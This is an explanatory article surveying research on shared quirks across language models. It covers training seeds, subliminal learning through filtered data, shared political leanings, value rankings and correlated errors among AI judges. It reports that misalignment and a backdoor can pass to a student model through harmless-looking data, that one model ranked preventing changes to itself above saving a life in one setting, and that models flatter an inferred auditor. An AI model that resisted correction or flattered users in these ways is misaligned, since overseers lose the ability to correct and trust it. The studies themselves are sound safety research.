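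The models' predictions improved throughout, so two runs can diverge while both improve. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they began. Larger models reconverged faster, so seeds may matter less in commercial models, which are far larger than any tested here.

Runs with different seeds agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended training further apart than they had started. Many of the shared quirks involve nouns and unusual names, the kinds of words for which the seed mattered most in these small models. A favorite word or name that appears in several companies' models therefore probably has a stronger cause than chance in training.

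Correlation can be high even when two models differ in mode collapse, so the high correlations between seeds that Michaelov and colleagues found are compatible with the divergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found. In the earlier example of three trees, sharpening raised the favorite's share from 50% to about 78%. The log-probabilities before and after correlate almost perfectly, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.33 bits.

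### Natural fingerprints

Seeds also leave traces in the text that models write. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens and changed one condition at a time. Each model continued the openings of up to a million web pages, and a neural classifier learned to identify which model wrote each text. For comparison, the researchers tested six public base models from different developers.

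The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy the classifier closed, so the results for three models and for six are roughly comparable.

| What differed | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (six public models) | 85.0% | 16.7% | 82% |
| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion weights) | 55.6% | 33.3% | 33% |
| Learning rate | 49.4% | 33.3% | 24% |
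| Random seed | 46.1% | 33.3% | 19% |
| Weight decay | 43.0% | 33.3% | 15% |
| Starting weights only | 39.9% | 33.3% | 10% |

The learning rate sets how large each adjustment to the weights is, and weight decay steadily shrinks the weights. Every condition left a detectable trace, but differences between developers left a much stronger one. Much of that stronger trace probably comes from the training data. For example, the Japanese model Sarashina2 often wrote "XXXX", which developers use to mask telephone numbers and email addresses in training text. The public models differed in other ways too, so the 82% doesn't measure the effect of data alone.

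Most of the detectable difference between seeds seems to be in how often models use particular words. A classifier that only counted tokens reached 44.5%, close to the neural classifier's 46.1%. The order of the training data affected word frequencies more than the starting weights did.

The traces weakened when Suzuki and colleagues continued training to a trillion tokens, so the runs grew more alike as they learned more from the same text. But fine-tuning created new traces. When they fine-tuned three copies of one base model on the same examples in different orders, the neural classifier identified the right copy 40.3% of the time.

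Post-training can turn a slight preference into a strong one, so a small difference between runs could matter more afterward. Chance could therefore decide between two names that the training text makes almost equally likely, and companies with similar data could end up with models that have different favorites. Chance is much less likely to overturn a strong preference in the text. Neither seed study tested favorite names or numbers, so how often chance decides them is still unknown.

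## Whether preferences can pass between models through unrelated data

A model's starting weights only slightly affect its ordinary text, but they matter much more when one model trains on another's output. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's preference for owls by training only on lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Unlike a copied name or phrase, the word "owl" appears nowhere in the training text. If the effect also occurs between independently trained models, quirks could spread between companies without showing up in searches of the training data.

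### The owl experiment

In the procedure described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is an ordinary chat model with an instruction such as "You love owls" in its system prompt. Researchers ask it to continue short number sequences and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the instruction. Researchers train it on the remaining requests and replies, then ask it questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word." Many studies also train a control student on numbers from a model without the instruction, since any fine-tuning might change a model's favorite animal.

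The effect can be very large. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 sequences generated by a copy of itself that had been told to love cats. With the most favorable training method, the student model then named cats in 87% of its answers. The preference can also appear unprompted. When asked for their favorite animal, many students answered "Qwen", their own name, but they still mentioned the teacher's animal in replies to everyday questions.

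Preferences can also pass through data other than number lists, and they can affect images as well as text. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and written reasoning. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov had teachers count shapes in pictures and write numbers from a range that depended on the count. Students trained on these answers later chose the picture of the teacher's favorite animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than control students. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues connected students trained on numbers to an image generator, which then drew the student's favorite animal more often. The student's favorite color or style did not carry over to the images.

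Skills can pass this way too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a teacher trained to count letters improved a student's counting through its answers to unrelated instructions. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher that answered 93% of counting questions correctly, compared with 10% for the untrained model, and students again improved more than controls. They also reproduced the transfer of a backdoor, a hidden rule that made the teacher answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name.

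Cloud and colleagues found that harmful behavior can also pass from a misaligned teacher to its student. Kitkana and Arora (2026) warn in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that a student could therefore become misaligned by training on data that would get through safety screening because none of it is harmful.

### Why a student follows a teacher with the same starting weights

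Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. If a teacher and student start from the same weights, one small training step toward the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. The theorem covers teachers that acquired their trait through training, not through a prompt.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the main step in symbols. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\Delta\theta_T$ the change that gave the teacher its trait. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, a table of how much each number-related output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta\theta_T$. A small gradient step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

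$$\delta\theta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta\theta_T$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's change shows how far the two point the same way:

$$\Delta\theta_T \cdot \delta\theta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher, and it points partly toward the teacher if the trait changed the number outputs at all. If the teacher gained its trait through a small gradient step, the student's step strengthens the same trait.

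Suppose a tiny network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. Its score for a certain number is $a + b$, and its score for "owl" is $3a + b$. Training one copy, the teacher, to say "owl" moves its weights to $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$. This raises its owl score from 0 to 1 and also raises its number score to 0.4. A second copy, the student, starts with both weights at 0 and is trained only to match the teacher's number score. Both weights affect that score equally, so training changes them equally, and the student reaches 0.4 with $a = b = 0.2$. This also raises its owl score from 0 to 0.8.

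The result can differ if the student is an unrelated network. Suppose the student's number score is still $a + b$ but its owl score is $a - b$. Training would again move the weights to 0.2 each and match the number score, but the owl score would stay at 0.

The proof covers only one small training step, while real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora tested a longer run using small networks with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher to read digits, then trained a student only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student read 55% of digits correctly, compared with about 10% by chance.

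At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the one that would improve its digit reading. The cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075 but was positive in 78% of the steps. When they removed the shared part of the gradient, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the extra outputs equally well. A very slight push toward the teacher can therefore add up over many steps.

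Even when a teacher and student share starting weights, a trait may not pass between them. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals, then trained students to match only the teachers' scores for handwritten digits. With a small, simple network, the student made the mistake about 41% as often as its teacher. With convolutional networks, a common design for images, almost none of the confusion passed to the student, because the digit scores contained too little information about what had changed in the teacher.

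### How much the training method matters

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product adjusts it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the adjustment can have, and $\alpha$ scales its size. Nief and colleagues found that preferences passed most strongly at intermediate ranks. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

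Feng and colleagues show that this pattern came from using the same learning rate at every rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks gave the strongest transfer. Transfer does not require LoRA. Training all the weights on 25,800 sequences produced a student that named cats only 3% of the time, but training them on 500,000 sequences transferred the preference strongly.

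Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with little data and many adjustable weights can memorize the sequences. Limiting the weights or adding much more data favors a simpler solution, which may include the teacher's preference. Repeating the same data didn't have the same effect as adding new data. At high ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 sequences transferred less of the preference than two passes over 25,800.

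Commercial training uses a lot of data, which could help such preferences pass between models, but it also mixes text from many sources. In a related experiment with prose, Feng and colleagues diluted a biased teacher's answers with ordinary ones. This weakened the transfer, and when the biased share was small enough, the student showed no sign of the preference.

A preference acquired this way may also appear only in certain settings. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. The trained model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers with the same prompt, 13% with no system prompt, and 1% with Qwen's usual one. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%. A quirk that passed between commercial models this way might therefore be absent from many of the settings where people use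 them.

### Tests between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model passed its preferences to a student through numbers mainly when both came from the same base model. They also failed to transfer preferences between independently initialized models. Outside researchers couldn't tell from these results which shared property mattered, because two copies of a model share their starting weights, training text, size and design.

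In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo varied these properties separately in small Pythia and OLMo base models. They trained teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal. The teachers then wrote number sequences, and each student trained on 10,000 filtered sequences. Control students trained on numbers from the untuned model. The researchers measured the probability each student assigned to the animal's name, averaged over 50 sentences.

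The experiment included thousands of student models trained with different settings. A run passed if its student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows the share of runs that passed and, among those, the median rise in the animal's probability over a matched control.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
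|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
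| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some students would beat every control by chance. To estimate how many, Tang and colleagues shuffled the labels of treated and control students 20,000 times. For Pythia and OLMo pairs, at most 229 students beat every control in 95% of the shuffles, but the actual number was 774. The results were just as clear in every other row, so none of the shared properties is strictly necessary for transfer.

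The transfer between different models is weak, though. The 2.5-point gain for Pythia and OLMo comes from only the most successful 14% of runs, so the typical gain across all runs was presumably smaller. The role of the starting weights is also less clear than the theorem suggests. Sharing them helped in Pythia, but OLMo models that shared only their starting weights did no better than those that shared neither weights nor text.

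These number experiments used models with about a billion weights or fewer, and the researchers deliberately implanted every preference. They also chose animals that the models already favored somewhat. In Pythia, many of the strongest transfers between different models came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability, though the researchers could detect weaker transfer earlier. Pythia and OLMo also have similar tokenizers, so the comparison doesn't test transfer between models that split text into tokens very differently.

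Tang and colleagues passed preferences between larger models with another method, in which the student writes text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, which included a teacher with 6.9 billion weights and pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. But the teacher can give "bear" a higher probability even when the word never appears in the text. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Companies rarely give outsiders their models' full probabilities, so a rival would struggle to use this method.

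A single failed transfer can also mislead, because reversing the teacher and student can give a very different result. A model may be good at passing on a preference but bad at acquiring one. In the tests with probabilities, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little from any of them. The two abilities also developed at different times during pretraining.

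Feng and colleagues ran the best comparison for larger models trained on numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named them in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had a single run, though runs with 200,000 sequences showed the same gap.

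Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that subliminal learning does not transfer between models. They tested this indirectly by changing the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo 3 7B to give each model a preference or emotion, then checking whether the change helped it predict text from the other model with the same trait. The change made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers and made no difference to its predictions of Qwen's ordinary prose. Neither model trained on the other's text, so the test does not show a failed transfer. The result suggests that the two models express the same trait differently in numbers, which fits the weak transfer that Feng and colleagues found.

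### Why prose crosses between families more easily

Preferences pass between model families more readily through ordinary writing. In 2026, Andrew Draganov and colleagues described a method called phantom transfer. They gave a teacher model a preference, such as for the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and had it answer everyday instructions. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject, first with fixed rules and then with a model that looked for subtle signs of the preference. Student models from other families still acquired the preference from the filtered answers.

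The filters probably missed some clues. Feng and colleagues listed words that hint at Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", and found at least one in about one answer in 200. When a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, repeated the check on a sample, it rejected about half the answers that contained a listed word but only 2% of the others. They then created new data and filtered it with Gemini, and a student trained on this data named Catholicism about half as often. They ran this only once, but the result suggests that much of the preference passes through faint hints in the text's meaning, which any model could learn from.

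An existing dataset can carry a preference even if the teacher wrote none of it. A method called logit-linear selection starts with pairs of answers in which people preferred one, $r^+$, to the other, $r^-$. For each request $p$, it measures how much an instruction $s$, such as "You really love owls", shifts a model $\pi$ toward the preferred answer:

$$w = \log \frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log \frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)}$$

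If the instruction raises the odds of the preferred answer from 2:1 to 3:1, $w$ is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. Researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student on them with DPO. Feng and colleagues confirmed that this can make a student write about owls, even when they removed answers that mention owls or used datasets in which owls hardly appear. According to Tang and colleagues, the method's inventors also transferred preferences between model families.

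Kim and Choi (2026) report in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge model can pass on a hidden trait through its scores alone. The student model trained only on its own answers and received no text from the judge. This is closer to normal practice than training on number lists, because developers often use models to select or score training data. If several companies used the same judge model, its preferences could reach all their models. However, the experiment used a judge with a known trait and did not examine commercial training.

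### What in the numbers carries a preference

Number lists contain no words like "reverence", so something else must carry the preference, possibly how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted the first numbers in a teacher's sequences, then built new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. The new sequences kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier researchers, working with larger chat models, had shuffled numbers between sequences and lost most of the effect, which suggests that the order of the numbers matters more in those models.

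Another theory is that particular numbers are linked to particular animals inside a model. Amir Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain number tokens, such as "087", and that training on those numbers raises the probability of "owl". But Simon Schrodi and colleagues removed such linked tokens from the training data and still found transfer. They traced most of the effect to a few places where teachers with different favorite animals would choose different next tokens.

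The link between a model's preference and the numbers it writes may be mostly accidental. If a cat-loving model wrote more nines because people say cats have nine lives, the link would depend on meaning, and damaging the model's weights should weaken it. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and student. Transfer instead became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Accidental links would also explain why shared weights help transfer so much. The weak transfer between model families suggests that a small part of the link comes from something different models have in common, but nobody has identified it.

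Blank and colleagues offer an explanation of what the student learns. They compared a model's internal activity $h$ with and without the instruction to love an animal, and averaged the difference over many requests $x$:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\right]$$

The result is a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers can add to a model's activity to push it toward the trait. When Blank and colleagues removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers used to train the student, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to a teacher with no instruction, the student acquired the preference. Training also gave the student a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of the effect.

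Blank and colleagues reported that a preference passes between models only if its steering vector also works directly. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, preferences for rabbits and frogs didn't pass, and their steering vectors didn't work either. Feng and colleagues later transferred both preferences in the same model using rank-1 LoRA and a better learning rate. Hadley and Gultepe found matching vectors in students only when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector, not an instruction. They used different models from Blank and colleagues and calculated the vectors differently, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

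When a preference passes between models, it can also spread to related options. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), Zhao and Zhong trained students on data from teachers with favorite colors, animals or cities, then measured the students' probabilities for all 30 options in the category. A student trained on data from a teacher that preferred emerald could show a larger proportional increase in its probability for "green" than for "emerald". In 75% of 900 cases, the option that gained the most was not the teacher's favorite. In 56%, at least one option from the same group, such as a similar color, gained more than the favorite.

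Zhao and Zhong also compared several of the proposed carriers. Across twelve sets of experiments with Qwen2.5, the effects of steering vectors correlated with the pattern of transfer at 0.35 to 0.81. Similarity between teachers' shifts in number and token frequencies correlated at 0.28 to 0.72. Measures based on linked tokens correlated much less, at −0.13 to 0.44. Every teacher and student in these experiments shared a base model, so the comparison can't show what carries a preference between model families.

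### Whether natural quirks could spread this way

Subliminal learning is a more likely explanation for quirks that related models share. Community developers often build new models from the same open base model, and companies reuse their own models' answers when training the next version. A preference could survive several such steps. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that when a trait reached the first student in a chain of models, it faded only slowly in later ones.

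Independently trained models don't share starting weights, so the theorem gives no reason to expect transfer between them. The experiments show that some transfer is possible, but even a million number sequences gave Llama only a slight preference for cats. That is too weak to explain why models almost always name oak when asked for a tree. Later preference tuning might strengthen such a preference, but nobody has tested the two steps together.

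Preferences could more plausibly pass between different companies' models through prose than through lists of random numbers, because developers train on answers from one another's models but don't usually train on such lists. The experiment in which OLMo 3 started calling itself Claude resembles phantom transfer, because the answers it trained on had Claude's style but never named Claude.

Because preferences tend to blur, subliminal learning is also a poor explanation for very specific shared quirks. A student might pick up a general liking for gentle fantasy names this way, but it is more likely to learn the exact name Elara from text that contains it. In ordinary distillation, developers have no reason to remove "oak" or "Elara" from the teacher's answers, so a student can learn these words directly.

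In these experiments, researchers gave the teacher a known trait and tested whether a student acquired it. They did not trace a naturally occurring quirk from one company's model to another's through data that didn't contain it. To test this, researchers could take a teacher that already favors "oak", remove all mentions of trees from its answers, and train another company's base model on them. They could then train a second copy of that base model on similarly filtered answers from a control teacher that differs only in its favorite tree. If the first student named oaks more often than the second, the teacher's natural preference would have passed through the filtered text.

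## Shared tastes, opinions and mistakes

A shared taste for oak does little harm. Shared political opinions, shared views on the value of different people's lives, or shared mistakes would matter more, because people ask models for advice and developers use models to check other models' work. Models from different companies agree on some of these things, although part of the agreement disappears when the wording or setting of a question changes.

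### Names, cities and numbers

Blumer and colleagues asked five models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba which of two options they preferred. The options were common American first names, numbers below 1,000, and city names invented by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each category, the researchers arranged about 200 items into 200 pairs, with each item in two pairs. They gave each model every pair in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per category.

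For each feature, such as starting with a vowel, the researchers calculated how often the option with more of that feature won. A model with no preference would score 50%. The last column shows the results for three random rankings in place of the models. The city results exclude Alibaba's model.

| Feature | Models | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Higher number | 70% to 79% | 41% to 55% |
| Name more common among babies born in 2020 | 65% to 75% | 47% to 51% |
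| Name starts with a vowel | 60% to 76% | 40% to 48% |
| City starts with a vowel | 53% to 64% | 47% to 61% |
| Name has softer sounds | 53% to 62% | 48% to 58% |
| City has softer sounds | 57% to 61% | 49% to 52% |

The 20,000 comparisons involve only 200 pairs. A model that ranked names for some unrelated reason would choose the same winners repeatedly, and by luck those winners might often start with a vowel. To estimate the effect of luck, Blumer and colleagues ranked the items at random 25,000 times and used each ranking to pick a winner in every pair. When a feature separates all 200 pairs, a random ranking usually favors the items with that feature in about 42% to 58% of pairs.

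The preferences for higher numbers and recently popular names are far too strong to be accidents of this kind. The preference for soft sounds is much less certain. The study's title calls these "bouba" sounds, after an experiment in which people match the made-up word "bouba" with rounded shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones. No single model's score is far outside the random range, but all the models lean the same way for both names and cities.

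Other preferences differed between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini chose the first of two cities only 39% of the time. Two models' apparent dislike of round numbers may not be real, because when the researchers compared otherwise similar numbers, multiples of 10 were chosen clearly more than half the time.

Nobody gave people the same pairs, so some of these tastes may be human ones. Parents, after all, made the names of 2020 popular.

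### Similar personalities

Models from different companies also tend to adopt a similar manner. Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, tested nine models from nine developers. They gave each model two traits, such as "poetic" and "structured", and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge model read the reply and decided which trait it showed. After 10,256 tests per model, the researchers ranked 144 traits by Elo rating, a chess system in which beating a strong opponent counts for more.

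The rankings had an average correlation of 0.76 across pairs of models. "Structured" ranked first for six of the nine models, and "foolish" and "sycophantic" were in the bottom 15 for all nine. The rankings differed most for traits in the middle, such as "poetic" and "playful".

The most similar pair was GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.91. GPT-5.1 was less similar to OpenAI's own GPT-4o, at 0.83, although Krishna and colleagues think the two probably share a base model. "Poetic" ranked 29th for GPT-4o and 124th for GPT-5.1. If they do share a base model, later training can change a model's manner enough that it resembles a competitor's model more than its predecessor.

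The same judge scored all nine models. If it tends to label any competent reply "structured", the models would look more alike than they are.

### Political opinions

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models fell in a narrow region to the left of parliament's center. Their positions within it were not predicted by the developer's country or by whether the developer had published the model's weights. The leading models from 19 families agreed with one another slightly more than politicians of the same party did (92.3% and 88.6%, on a scale that gives partial credit for similar answers).

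The multiple-choice format doesn't fully explain this lean. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that eight models all favored left-wing and libertarian arguments in open-ended answers. In the role-play scenarios of *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left, with Grok the exception. But models with similar overall positions can still disagree on individual issues. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that nine models took the same side on only 8 of 24 issues.

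The lean also changed when Barmettler asked about real decisions instead of general proposals. He gave leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. The models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more. They also differed from one another. Grok 4.20 voted yes only three times, opposing both progressive and conservative proposals, while GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision in 47 of the 48. The votes took place between 2021 and 2026, so GPT-5.4 may have learned some results in training.

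A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions that divide American voters. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. This share fell to 14% to 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85% to 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

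Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, the models chose the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time. The shared lean may therefore partly reflect a shared guess about the audience rather than a fixed opinion.

### Choosing between lives, money and other outcomes

To look for values more broadly, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Their method treats the utility of outcome $x$ as varying from one choice to the next around an average $\mu_x$, with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

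$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

More capable models had more similar utilities, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data causes this, but didn't test it. Some similarity is unsurprising, since any sensible ranking puts a cure for a disease above a nuclear war.

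Their most striking result concerns a single model. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers obtained such figures by fitting a curve, $U(N) = a \ln N + b$, to the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country. If two countries have the same $a$, then $N_1$ lives in one are worth as much as $N_2$ in the other when

$$\frac{N_2}{N_1} = e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$$

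Modest differences in utility can produce alarming exchange rates, because a difference in $b$ of 2.3 times $a$ gives a rate of ten to one.

Forced choices may also depend more on the wording of a question or the order of its options than on any value the model holds. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by asking each question in both orders and combining the results, so a model that always chose option A would look indifferent. Their results were also similar when the questions were rephrased or translated.

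Changing the task has a larger effect. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the test on five models with 50 outcomes. They asked the question either alone or as part of a request to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 61% of the outcomes moved significantly in at least one comparison. The researchers also measured exchange rates, defined as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities. For the typical pair, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest.

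In a related test of country preferences, Trhlik and colleagues compared the effect of changing the task with that of ordinary noise. Changing the task significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of comparisons, versus 10% for rephrasing and 5% for changing the temperature.

Choices about human lives and the model's own survival were among the least stable. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

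The stable preferences in these rankings, such as saving a life over receiving money, match what most people would choose, so they are hardly quirks. The strange trade-offs are better candidates for quirks, but they depend on the setting, and neither study shows that models from different companies share them.

### Shared wrong answers

Mistakes are easier to study than values because a test has correct answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

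Some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so it is easy for models to agree more often than random picking would produce. But this doesn't explain why more accurate models agree more. On the first leaderboard, the researchers' statistical model predicts about 13.5 points more agreement between two models whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average than between two average ones. Having the same developer adds only 2.2 points. On the second leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy adds 5.0 points, and having the same developer adds more, at 6.6.

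*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. The measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it compares how likely two models are to choose the same option with how likely unrelated models with the same accuracies would be to do so.

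Better models may share more mistakes because the questions they still miss tend to have an especially tempting wrong option. Some shared mistakes could also be faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same one of nine wrong options, as you would expect if the answer key were wrong and the models right.

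Newer models still fail on the same problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems that weren't multiple-choice. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems. In a test of 15 models on mixed questions, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them, so the correlation was only modestly lower between models from different developers.

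### Why a second model adds less checking than it seems

Suppose two models review 1,000 false claims. Model A accepts 100 of them, and model B accepts 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, A also accepts a tenth of the 50 that B accepts, so both models accept only five of the same false claims.

Now suppose that both models learned the same misconception, and both accept the 30 claims that repeat it. Their other mistakes, 70 for A and 20 for B, are unrelated and overlap on only about one claim, so about 31 false claims now get past both models. Each model is as accurate as before, but A now catches only 19 of B's 50 mistakes instead of 45.

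Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the example with the misconception, $\rho$ is about 0.4.

Choosing the second model from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen because lower correlation reduces only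 the second term of the formula, and a less accurate second model can cancel the gain.

Adding more models has limited value for the same reason. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the equivalent number of independent votes is

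$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%.

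Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the shared errors may be ambiguous sentences that the models consistently interpret differently from most people. Across three datasets, the same formula gives 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

Shared mistakes also distort the scores that models give one another. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark other models' answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%). All nine models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

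Shared judgments could directly affect people outside research. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap.

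### Whether shared values are intended or copied

Models can share a value without one having acquired it from another, because their developers may be aiming for the same kind of assistant. Customers want clear, organized answers, and few want flattery. OpenAI has openly tried to make its models less sycophantic, and Krishna and colleagues cite its report that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. Krishna and colleagues describe the models' similar personalities as a tacit consensus among developers, but add that similar training text, overlapping groups of raters and similar safety rules could also produce them.

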